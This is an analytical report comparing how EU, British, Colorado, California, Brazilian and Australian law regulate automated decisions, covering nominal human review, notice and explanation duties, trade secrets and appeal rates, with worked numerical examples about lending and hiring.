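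Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments' ambassadors failed to agree on the mandate on 7 October 2026 and succeeded two weeks later. The late changes Rijo describes concern trade secrets and a report on small companies' obligations, so the June wording on Article 22 has probably survived. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises the agreed changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, though Germany objected mainly to weak protection for trade secrets.

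The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo reports that the package has since drawn more than 1,000 amendments. The political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Cornelißen expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. It cannot start negotiating with the Council until it does, so the EU's Article 22 still applies unchanged in December 2026.

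### Colorado and California

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024 tried to prevent wrong decisions by regulating what companies do before they use an AI system on anyone. It did not replace a ban, because Colorado never had one. The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in consequential decisions. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. The act also contained safeguards: notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

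Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the act but voiced concern about its effect on the industry, and legislators later postponed it from February to June 2026. Before the act could take effect, they passed Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the preventive requirements (the duty of care and the impact assessments) and keeps a version of the requirements for notice, correction and human review. The new rules apply from 1 January 2027.

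Preventive duties reduce the number of wrong decisions, while safeguards correct some of those already made. If an impact assessment had led the lender in the earlier example to cut its wrong refusals from 5% to 4%, 1,000 more people would have received the right answer immediately, whereas the safeguards corrected only 240 decisions. Nobody knows whether Colorado's assessments would have achieved a similar reduction, because no company ever had to carry one out under the act, and many might have produced only paperwork.

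California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them for technology that replaces human decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must tell people before it uses such technology on them, explain on request how it used the technology, and let them opt out. It must also assess the risks, a preventive duty of the kind Colorado abandoned.

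The opt-out works much like Article 22 as Tosoni read it, since a business may automate the decision unless the person objects. Someone who opts out in time avoids a wrong automated decision, whereas a British applicant can only contest it afterwards. But a Californian business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, because it takes staff time only when someone appeals. Employers also need not offer the opt-out for a hiring tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

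### Brazil's review without a human

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 also allowed fully automated decisions, but gave people the right to have a natural person review them. President Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person" in a provisional measure that December. Congress put the guarantee back, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. Bolsonaro argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit.

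Brazilians can still ask for a review of an automated decision, but the review may also be automated. Running the same system again on the same data normally produces the same refusal, so an automated review corrects nothing unless the data or the system has changed. If a paid bill is still recorded as a default, for example, the review can help once someone corrects the entry, but rerunning the system will not reveal that it gives unpaid bills too much weight.

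### Cost and legal certainty

Cost is also the main argument for relaxing the European rules. The Council's June draft presents the whole package as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs and improve competitiveness. If humans decided all 100,000 refusals in the earlier example at half an hour each, they would need 50,000 hours. Under a safeguard regime, they review only the refusals that people challenge, so the savings depend on how many people do so.

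| Share of notified people who challenge | Reviews | Staff hours | Saving compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 92% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60% |

The table assumes that 80% of refused applicants get a usable notice and that a review takes as long as an original decision. Most of the time saved in the first row comes from applicants who don't ask for a review, which also keeps the correction rate low. The 50,000 hours overstate the time the ban takes in practice, because firms with many applications can often use the contract exception. Bolsonaro's veto is another reason to be wary of the cost argument, since he used it against human review itself.

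Businesses also want rules they can predict. The industry association AAVIT sees the Digital Omnibus as a chance to strengthen legal certainty. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the Council's retreat from simplification a step in entirely the wrong direction. The complaint about uncertainty is fair for Article 22, given the long dispute over whether it was a prohibition.

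The European data protection authorities agree that legal certainty matters. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package, and the Council's presidency used that opinion for its second draft. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that changes to the GDPR must "actually clarify obligations and bring legal certainty" while keeping a high level of protection.

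By that standard the British change is a partial success. For decisions based on ordinary data, firms no longer have to guess what "necessary" means, but they still have to guess what counts as meaningful human involvement, and a minister can change the answer. A wrong guess now does less damage. Under the ban, a firm that could use none of the exceptions broke the law with every decision its staff rubber-stamped. In Britain, the same firm can admit that a machine decides and offer the safeguards. It therefore has less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, which is probably the best practical argument for the British law.

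### Consent and accuracy

The consent exception was a weak part of the ban. A tenant who needs a flat will tick the letting agent's consent box, and the automated decision will be the same as it would have been without the tick. British firms no longer need this consent for ordinary data, and tenants lose nothing where it was an empty formality. But under the GDPR people must give consent freely, so a firm that complies properly has to offer a human decision to anyone who refuses. Where firms did that, the British change took away people's chance to choose a human decision beforehand. The weakness of consent is also not a reason to support the Commission's proposal, which kept the consent exception.

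Supporters of change can also point out that machines may decide better than people, and where they do, a ban harms the people it is meant to protect.

However, nothing in Articles 22A to 22D requires an organisation to show that its system is more accurate than the staff it replaces. A lender whose employees were wrong in 3% of refusals may switch to a machine that is wrong in 10%. At a correction rate of 4.8%, the number of uncorrected wrong refusals would rise from 2,856 to 9,520. If accuracy is the reason for allowing automation, the law should require evidence of it. California's exemption for hiring tools comes closest, because it requires the tool to work for its purpose, though not to outperform a human recruiter. Colorado's impact assessments might have produced some of the evidence, but the requirement to carry them out never applied.

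### Who has to act

Opponents of the change object that it leaves the affected person to find out what happened and contest the decision. Applicants refused under the contract exception already had to do this. The burden is new only in cases that the ban used to cover, such as the automatic fraud list or the authority without an authorising law, where a human previously had to decide first.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* concluded that people often do not know that organisations are using AI in ways that affect them. Witnesses told the committee about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker who does not know that software flagged her has no reason to ask for human intervention. Article 22C obliges her employer to tell her if the software made the decision, but not if it only alerted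 a manager who then disciplined her.

The committee called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and risk-based rules for the rest. It did not ask Parliament to bring back the old Article 22. An organisation cannot escape a ban on a particular use by adding a nominal reviewer, as it could with a ban on full automation. But such a ban would not help the refused borrower unless Parliament counted automated lending among the most dangerous uses.

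Opponents also regret losing a clear rule. To enforce a prohibition, a regulator only has to show that a machine decided alone and that no exception applied. Under a safeguard regime, it has to establish whether notices reach people, whether staff handle challenges properly and whether reviewers actually examine the decisions, which takes far more evidence. The European rule was never very clear, given the dispute over necessity and the ease of adding a human reviewer. Still, the French authority used it to stop lenders from fully automating credit scoring, and the ICO can no longer use Article 22 to do the same in Britain.

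## The test of whether a person took part

A regulator enforcing Article 22 or its British replacement must first establish that no human took a meaningful part in the decision. If someone did, neither the European ban nor the British safeguards apply. The person refused usually cannot tell whether anyone did, and the organisation decides how long its staff spend on each case.

Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, called nominal review "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). His examples include border searches based on airline booking records and content moderation on social media. Wagner argues that most rules regulate either the human or the machine, so they do not cover decisions that the two produce together.

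### What a nominal reviewer saves

If an employee of the lender with 100,000 refusals spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 830 hours. The lender's gain depends on what it would otherwise have to do to stay within the law.

| Lawful alternative | Hours it takes | Hours a nominal reviewer saves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no exception available: humans decide every case | 50,000 | 49,167 |
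| Safeguards, 50% of notified people challenge | 20,000 | 19,167 |
| Safeguards, 10% challenge | 4,000 | 3,167 |
| Safeguards, 2% challenge | 800 | None (33 hours more) |

At a 10% challenge rate, the incentive to add a nominal reviewer is about 15 times stronger under the ban than under the safeguards. At 2%, the incentive under the safeguards disappears, because handling the few challenges takes less time than having a reviewer approve everything. If better notices raised the challenge rate from 10% to 50%, avoiding the safeguards would save the lender six times as many hours. A regulator that improves notices therefore also has to check more closely for nominal reviewers.

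Not every European firm belongs in the first row. A lender that qualifies for the contract exception may already automate with safeguards, so it has the weaker incentive. A British lender whose system uses health data, however, usually still faces a ban. The table also leaves out the risk of being caught and fined. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

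### Four legal tests

The GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Davis and Schwemer (2023) point out in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that, if "solely" is read literally, any human influence takes a decision outside the ban. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, human oversight that is "just a token gesture" does not count, which closes part of this gap. Article 22 itself does not mention meaningful involvement.

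Britain put that idea into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result.

California's rules apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three things a reviewer must do or have for her involvement to count:

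- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Colorado's law instead applies based on how much the tool influences the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A tool can therefore be subject to Colorado's law even if its reviewer meets all three of California's conditions. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, rightly complains that this threshold is significantly lower than California's. But Colorado's legislators wrote the law for technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, so a low threshold fits its purpose.

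### One job application

A retailer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its software scores every CV and recommends rejecting 900 applicants. One of the 900 has the right experience, but under an unusual job title, and the software gives her 41 points out of 100. A trained recruiter sees the score beside her CV and has the authority to overrule it.

Suppose the recruiter approves all 900 rejections in an hour, at four seconds each. Then suppose she instead reads each CV for three minutes, which takes 45 hours, and still agrees with the software about this applicant.

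| Law | Four seconds | Three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies: the review is a token gesture | Unclear: depends on how strongly she relies on the score |
| United Kingdom | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| California | Applies: she analyses nothing | Does not apply if she understands the score and weighs the rest of the CV |
| Colorado | Applies | Under the draft rules, presumed to apply unless the employer shows otherwise |

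The applicant is wrongly rejected in both versions. But after the three-minute review, the British and Californian rules on automated decisions probably give her no right to another human review. In effect, the rules treat the first review as having protected her. Whether it did depends on how often reviewers catch a machine's errors.

She also cannot tell the two versions apart, because the rejection email would be identical. A regulator could use the software's logs to tell them apart, if the employer records when the recruiter opened and closed each CV.

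### Which step is the decision

Now suppose the recruiter carefully reads 100 applications but never opens the 900 that the software rejected. If the decision is whom to hire, a human made it, but if each rejection is a decision, the software made 900 of them alone. The employer can truthfully claim that a human chooses every new employee, even though no human considered nine in ten applicants.

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale named this the problem of locating the decision. Davis and Schwemer quote their observation that human intervention can vary "by stages or by particular decision outcomes". At the retailer, it varies by stage, since the software screens applicants and the recruiter selects from those who remain. At a lender whose system approves loans automatically but sends possible refusals to staff, it varies by outcome. Staff decide every refusal there, but no person is involved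 when the system approves a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

In the SCHUFA case, a different company carried out each of the two stages, and the CJEU treated the first company's score as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. Article 22 does not define "decision", but according to its recital the word may include a "measure". The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had inferred that lawmakers intended a broad meaning.

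Davis and Schwemer argued for a broad reading a few months before the judgment, but acknowledged the objection that it makes the word "solely" superfluous. That objection goes too far, since a lender that gives a score only modest weight still falls outside the ban. But the judgment did move the law towards "solely or predominantly", wording that the European Parliament failed to get into the GDPR.

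How strongly a firm must rely on a score remains hard to determine. A high rate of agreement, like the near-automatic refusals in OQ's case, is not decisive evidence of reliance because it can arise without any influence. A recruiter who rejects 90% of applicants without ever seeing the scores will reject about 90% of those the software rejected, even if her judgements are unrelated to the software's. If both are good at the job, they will agree even more often. A better test is to give recruiters the same CVs with different scores attached and see how many decisions change.

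The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) describes the ruling as reinforcing the right to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result. The customer had sought that explanation from the company that assessed her rather than the phone operator, and the 2023 judgment makes the company that built the score answerable for it.

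Job applicants may need the same protection, because many employers buy screening tools from vendors. Colorado officials have asked for comments on who should owe applicants the legal duties when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on its output. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### The British regulator's guidance

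The ICO published its current draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

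The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out the detailed criteria. A reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. She must act in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks therefore fail the test, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either.

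By these criteria, the recruiter who takes four seconds is a nominal reviewer, despite her training and authority. The recruiter who takes three minutes probably passes, but the employer cannot be certain because the criteria set no minimum time or expected rate of overruling. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part, which at least gives an inspector a record to examine.

In one of the draft's examples, a manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. This case is easy because the manager can compare clocking-in times with a rota. A CV score is harder to check, and the ICO warns that complex profiling can make an outcome difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge. If an employer's scoring system is opaque, even a conscientious recruiter's review may not count as meaningful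 involvement.

The draft is less clear about which step counts as the decision. It defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A CV score that influences a recruiter could fit that definition, which would bring British law close to the SCHUFA judgment. In the clocking-in example, however, the ICO treats the manager's warning as the decision and the system's flag as only data.

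Organisations might also avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by having humans set the rules in advance. The ICO says a system that accepts or rejects payment cards by type is only applying a human decision. An employer could make the same argument about software that rejects everyone without a degree. That rule might wrongly exclude thousands of capable applicants, and if the argument succeeded, they would have no statutory right to human review.

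In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO added that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overruling the system. Its 2026 recruitment report suggests that many employers largely ignored this advice. The human review that was supposed to take hiring outside the rules on solely automated decisions was often "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied", according to Reed Smith's summary of the findings in *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026).

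### Colorado's draft rules on influence

Colorado's officials are trying to define influence before the law takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two standards. Both presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if (1) its output, such as a score or ranking, concerns the person, (2) the decision-maker saw the output or the tool used it to screen what she saw, and (3) the outcome is consistent with the output. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*.

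The standards differ in what counts as a trivial factor and how an employer can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its impact on the outcome is trifling or incidental. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the recruiter recorded her own judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, a factor may be trivial if other factors played a significantly larger role. The employer would rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, understood the subject and had the authority to decide.

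The choice of standard matters when a small factor changes the result. Suppose an employer gives an interview 80% of the weight and a software score 20%, and hires anyone with a total of 60 or more. A candidate gets 58 in the interview and 50 from the software, so her total is 56.4 and she is rejected. If the software should have given her 70, her total would have been 60.4 and she would have been hired. Under Standard 1, the software score was clearly more than trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview counted for far more and that her interview score was also below 60.

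The department adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation. The choice brings Colorado much closer to California, because the employer's main defence is again that a knowledgeable person with authority looked at other information. A recruiter can meet all of these conditions even if the score of 41 at the top of the page changed how she read the CV.

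Crenshaw objects to the part of the presumption that depends on a consistent outcome. He argues that it confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools, since a reviewer who independently reaches the right answer will often agree with them. He is right that agreement proves little. But the presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and only the employer has the logs. An employer that hides the score until the recruiter has recorded her view would have good evidence that she judged independently, and would probably make better decisions too.

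CCIA asked for a broader exemption, a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law wherever a human retains full decision authority. The recruiter in the four-second example has full authority, so an employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs could cite her authority to avoid the law entirely.

Consumer groups think the draft is already too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organisations argued in comments for the 26 October hearing that firms could use several provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let firms "continue to avoid responsibility".

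One gap arises because Colorado's law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring software with a language model that summarises each CV in three lines. The summary leaves out the applicant's experience because of the unusual job title, and the recruiter, who reads only summaries, rejects her. The tool has caused her rejection as surely as the score of 41 did, but the law would probably not cover it. The ICO's criteria might, because a recruiter who never opens the CV has not taken the relevant data into account.

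## Notice and explanation

If a decision falls under the rules, the person's other rights depend on whether she finds out about it. In the formula for the correction rate, n is the share of wrongly refused people who receive a usable notice. A usable notice must reach the person, disclose that a machine made or shaped the decision, give reasons she can check against the facts, and explain how to challenge the outcome.

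Leaving out any one of these four elements weakens the notice. If a lender writes only that it cannot offer a loan at this time, the applicant won't know she has special rights. If it adds that the decision was automated but gives no reason, she can ask for a review but has nothing to show the reviewer. If a lender gets each element right for 80% of refused applicants and the failures are unrelated, only 41% receive a usable notice. The failures probably cluster, since a careless firm tends to be careless throughout, so the true figure would lie between 41% and 80%.

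### Before the decision or after it

Suppose an applicant knows that a bill she paid last year may still appear in her credit file as a default. If the lender tells her beforehand that a machine will score her on that file, she can have the entry corrected first, avoiding a wrong refusal and the delay it would cause. But she can prevent only the mistakes she foresees, and most applicants probably skip a notice that arrives before anything has gone wrong.

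A notice sent after an applicant is refused a flat can identify what counted against her, including an entry she didn't know about, but by then the flat may have gone to someone else.

Requiring notices only after adverse decisions also leaves out the borrower whom an automated system approves for a loan she cannot repay. In Colorado she receives the general notice before the decision and nothing afterwards, while a British lender must also inform her about the approval.

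### What each law requires

| Place | Before the decision | After an adverse decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Privacy notice disclosing automated decisions and their logic | Explanation if the person asks |
| United Kingdom | As in the EU | Information about the specific decision, without a request |
| California | Detailed notice when the business collects the data, or earlier | Explanation if the person asks |
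| Colorado | Short notice, which can be a public posting | Description within 30 days, more on request |
| Australia (national law) | Entry in the privacy policy | Nothing |

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires only "information about decisions". Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation must explain why a person received their particular outcome and how they can challenge it, not simply repeat its privacy notice. The ICO also recommends that the organisation list the contributing factors, disclose whether another company's data influenced the decision, and explain the right to challenge the decision when delivering it.

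The British safeguards for notice and explanation improve on the European ban, at least on paper. The binding articles of the GDPR do not expressly require a company to explain a particular refusal unless the person asks, so a refused applicant in Germany has to know that she can ask. If a human made the decision, she has no right to an explanation of automated logic even if she asks, because that duty covers only automated decisions.

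California's rules focus mostly on notice before use. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, the human's role, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. After the decision, people can request the output and an explanation of how the business used it. The rules cover only businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They would usually not require a small landlord to notify tenants about a screening tool.

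Colorado has no such size threshold. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* lets an organisation meet the duty to give advance notice with a prominent link or posting near the place where people apply. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must send the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it, an explanation of their rights, and instructions for requesting more information. On request, the person can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied that information.

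That list does not expressly include the reasons for the decision, which the act's predecessor required. An employer might comply by telling the job applicant with the unusual job title that its software scored her CV and that a recruiter relied on the score, without mentioning the title. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027 and could require more. The act itself requires only the types, categories and sources of data, plus instructions for requesting the data itself, although *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan.

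### Workers in California

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that would have made employers tell workers in advance which automated systems they used in decisions about them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 because he thought its "unfocused notification requirements" would burden businesses that used only innocuous tools. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 947, which requires notice only after a decision. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must tell the worker so in writing, name a contact and let the worker request a description of the data the system used.

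Newsom had a point about innocuous tools, since people stop reading notices when they get them about everything. But the timing of notice matters to a warehouse worker whose employer counts the minutes her scanner sits idle. If she knows about the count, she can report a broken scanner the same day, rather than learning of the count in a dismissal letter and having to prove weeks later that the scanner was broken.

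The state's privacy rules only partly make up for this. They require larger businesses to give advance notice, but only when no human is properly involved in the decision. SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it. If that person meets California's three conditions for human involvement, the privacy rules, including the advance notice requirement, do not apply.

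### What counts as an explanation

The most detailed judicial account of what makes a good explanation comes from the Dun & Bradstreet case. A customer known as CK was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the company gave her no further information. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling sided with the company.

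CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the scores the same method had produced over the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have checked whether the company was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, and a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the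 result.

This kind of explanation is easy to understand, but a lender can still choose an unhelpful one. Suppose an applicant has 50 points and needs 60. She lost 15 points because a paid bill was wrongly recorded as a default, and 10 because her income is modest. Removing either deduction would have got her the loan. If the lender truthfully tells her only that a higher income would have changed the outcome, she will probably give up, because her income is recorded correctly. To be sure of finding the error, she would need an explanation that covers every factor that could have reversed the decision on its own.

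The method can also expose a bad rule. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan at a different address has a strong argument to put to a reviewer, even though her data are correct.

She still cannot verify the explanation, which was CK's original problem. The expert's list would have let her do so, but most people would find it unreadable. A sensible regime would give the applicant the short explanation and let a regulator test it against the formula.

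### Trade secrets

The judgment partly adopts that arrangement. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that national law cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. SCHUFA, which withheld its factors and weights from OQ as a trade secret, could no longer decide for itself whether that claim justified withholding them.

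Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. CK's own case, however, had by then continued for more than five years after the first judgment in her favour.

Under Colorado's act, a company decides for itself whether to withhold a trade secret. It must tell the consumer that it is withholding something, but it does not have to show the material to anyone first. A developer can likewise withhold information from a lender that uses its tool, so the lender may have little to pass on to the consumer.

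### American credit notices

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to give applicants a right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The regulation that implements the act generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and includes a sample form with standard reasons to tick, such as insufficient income or a short time in the current job. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

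The two notices work well together. A ticked box for late payments does not identify the false default, but it prompts the applicant to check the report, where she can find it. Standard reasons work less well for modern scoring. If a model rejects someone because of an unusual combination of dozens of variables, no box on the form describes the reason, and the lender may be tempted to tick the closest one.

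The federal duty to give reasons applies whenever a lender refuses an applicant, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This is a great advantage over the European and British rules, because a lender cannot avoid the duty by adding a nominal human reviewer.

Under Colorado's act, a lender's federal notice also counts as the state notice if it meets the state's requirements, and the lender may add a brief statement that automated technology influenced the decision. A refused borrower in Colorado should therefore be told both the reasons for the decision and the role of automated technology, while a rejected job applicant is certain to be told only about the technology's role.

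### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is broad but requires very little. Organisations must list in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of significant decisions those programs make or substantially contribute to. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty can apply "even where a person makes the final decision". An organisation therefore cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer.

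The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, acknowledges in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that the national duty to disclose automated decision-making in privacy policies gives individuals no notice, no right to request information and no right to contest a decision. Western Australia has required all three from the bodies it regulates since July 2026, including a way to request human intervention. Under the national duty alone, almost no one who is refused will get an explanation, because a privacy policy cannot explain why a particular person was refused. The main readers of these policies will probably be journalists, researchers and regulators, who may use them to find systems worth investigating.

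### What organisations disclose in practice

Even this modest kind of disclosure has a poor record. In October 2025 the OAIC checked what 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had published under freedom of information rules. Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions, two (9%) probably did so without disclosing it, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 (74%) did. Some agencies in that last group may never have used their powers, so the 17% is not a compliance rate. Of the six actual or likely users, four had disclosed it.

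The British regulator, the ICO, reported in its *Key findings* that most of the privacy information it examined was too vague to inform candidates properly about how employers used their data or automated decisions. Employers often gave only general information about the tool or pointed to another company's privacy policy. Those that did not realise they were automating decisions had not set up the required safeguards, although many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The evidence comes from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO for *Recruitment rewired*. Other employers may well do worse, because firms with something to hide seldom volunteer.

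Some rejected candidates are not entitled to a notice. Employers use yes-or-no questions, which the ICO says they call "kill questions", to filter out people without the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. As in its payment-card example, the ICO treats this as applying a fixed rule rather than making a decision. An applicant with a foreign degree who wrongly answers "no" is rejected, and the employer need not send her the notice that might have revealed the mistake.

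### How large n might be

No single range for n is defensible across fields. For German credit, the vzbv survey suggests that roughly 36% of refused applicants at most had a reason they could use, or about 45% if the small sample understated the share. The true value of n is probably lower, because a usable notice needs three other things besides a clear reason. The British hiring evidence also suggests a low value but includes no count of candidates. A careful lender could still reach the 80% assumed in the earlier example, and a regulator could check whether one had by asking a random sample of refused applicants what they received. If n were 45% and the example's other rates stayed the same, the safeguards would correct 135 of the 5,000 wrong refusals.

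## Challenge and appeal

A usable notice leads to a correction only if the person challenges the decision (c in the formula) and a reviewer agrees (r). Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement requires organisations to publish these rates. The best evidence comes from American health insurers, social media platforms in the EU and American credit agencies. People make many of the insurance decisions, so those figures show how appeals work but don't measure the quality of automated decisions.

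### From complaint to outcome

Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as its rules required. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets users complain to the platform for free for at least six months after such a decision. They can also turn to an independent dispute body, as the photographer did in December 2025. Facebook's owner, Meta, restored the picture in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case and gives figures on how many other people drop out before the process ends.

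The Centre is free for users and accepts disputes about content that a platform removed in the last six months. The photographer had to open an account and complete a short form in one of seven languages, none of them Czech. In the year to March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, but about 12,400 were eligible. The rest lacked necessary information or concerned matters the Centre does not cover, such as hacked accounts.

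The Centre then asks the platform for the content so that it can review it. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default. Such default decisions made up 72% of its decisions. Platforms were especially unlikely to supply content in disputes about suspended accounts, doing so in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The Centre judged the content itself in about 2,900 cases, roughly one for every eight disputes it received.

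A platform's complaint form can also prevent users from submitting evidence. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

An outside body heard the photographer's case, but a borrower who uses Article 22 or 22C has to go back to the lender that refused her. The refusal stands while she waits. The Centre takes 65 days on average. American patients usually wait less, but a few days can matter more to them. One woman with cancer waited five weeks for a scan because her insurer at first refused it.

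A successful challenge may not change much. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. A user who wins by default may still not get the account back. Similarly, a borrower who gets a false default removed from her credit file still has to apply for the loan again.

### Insurance denials

Medicare Advantage plans are government-funded private health plans, mostly for Americans aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. Appeals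 therefore overturned about 9% of all denials.

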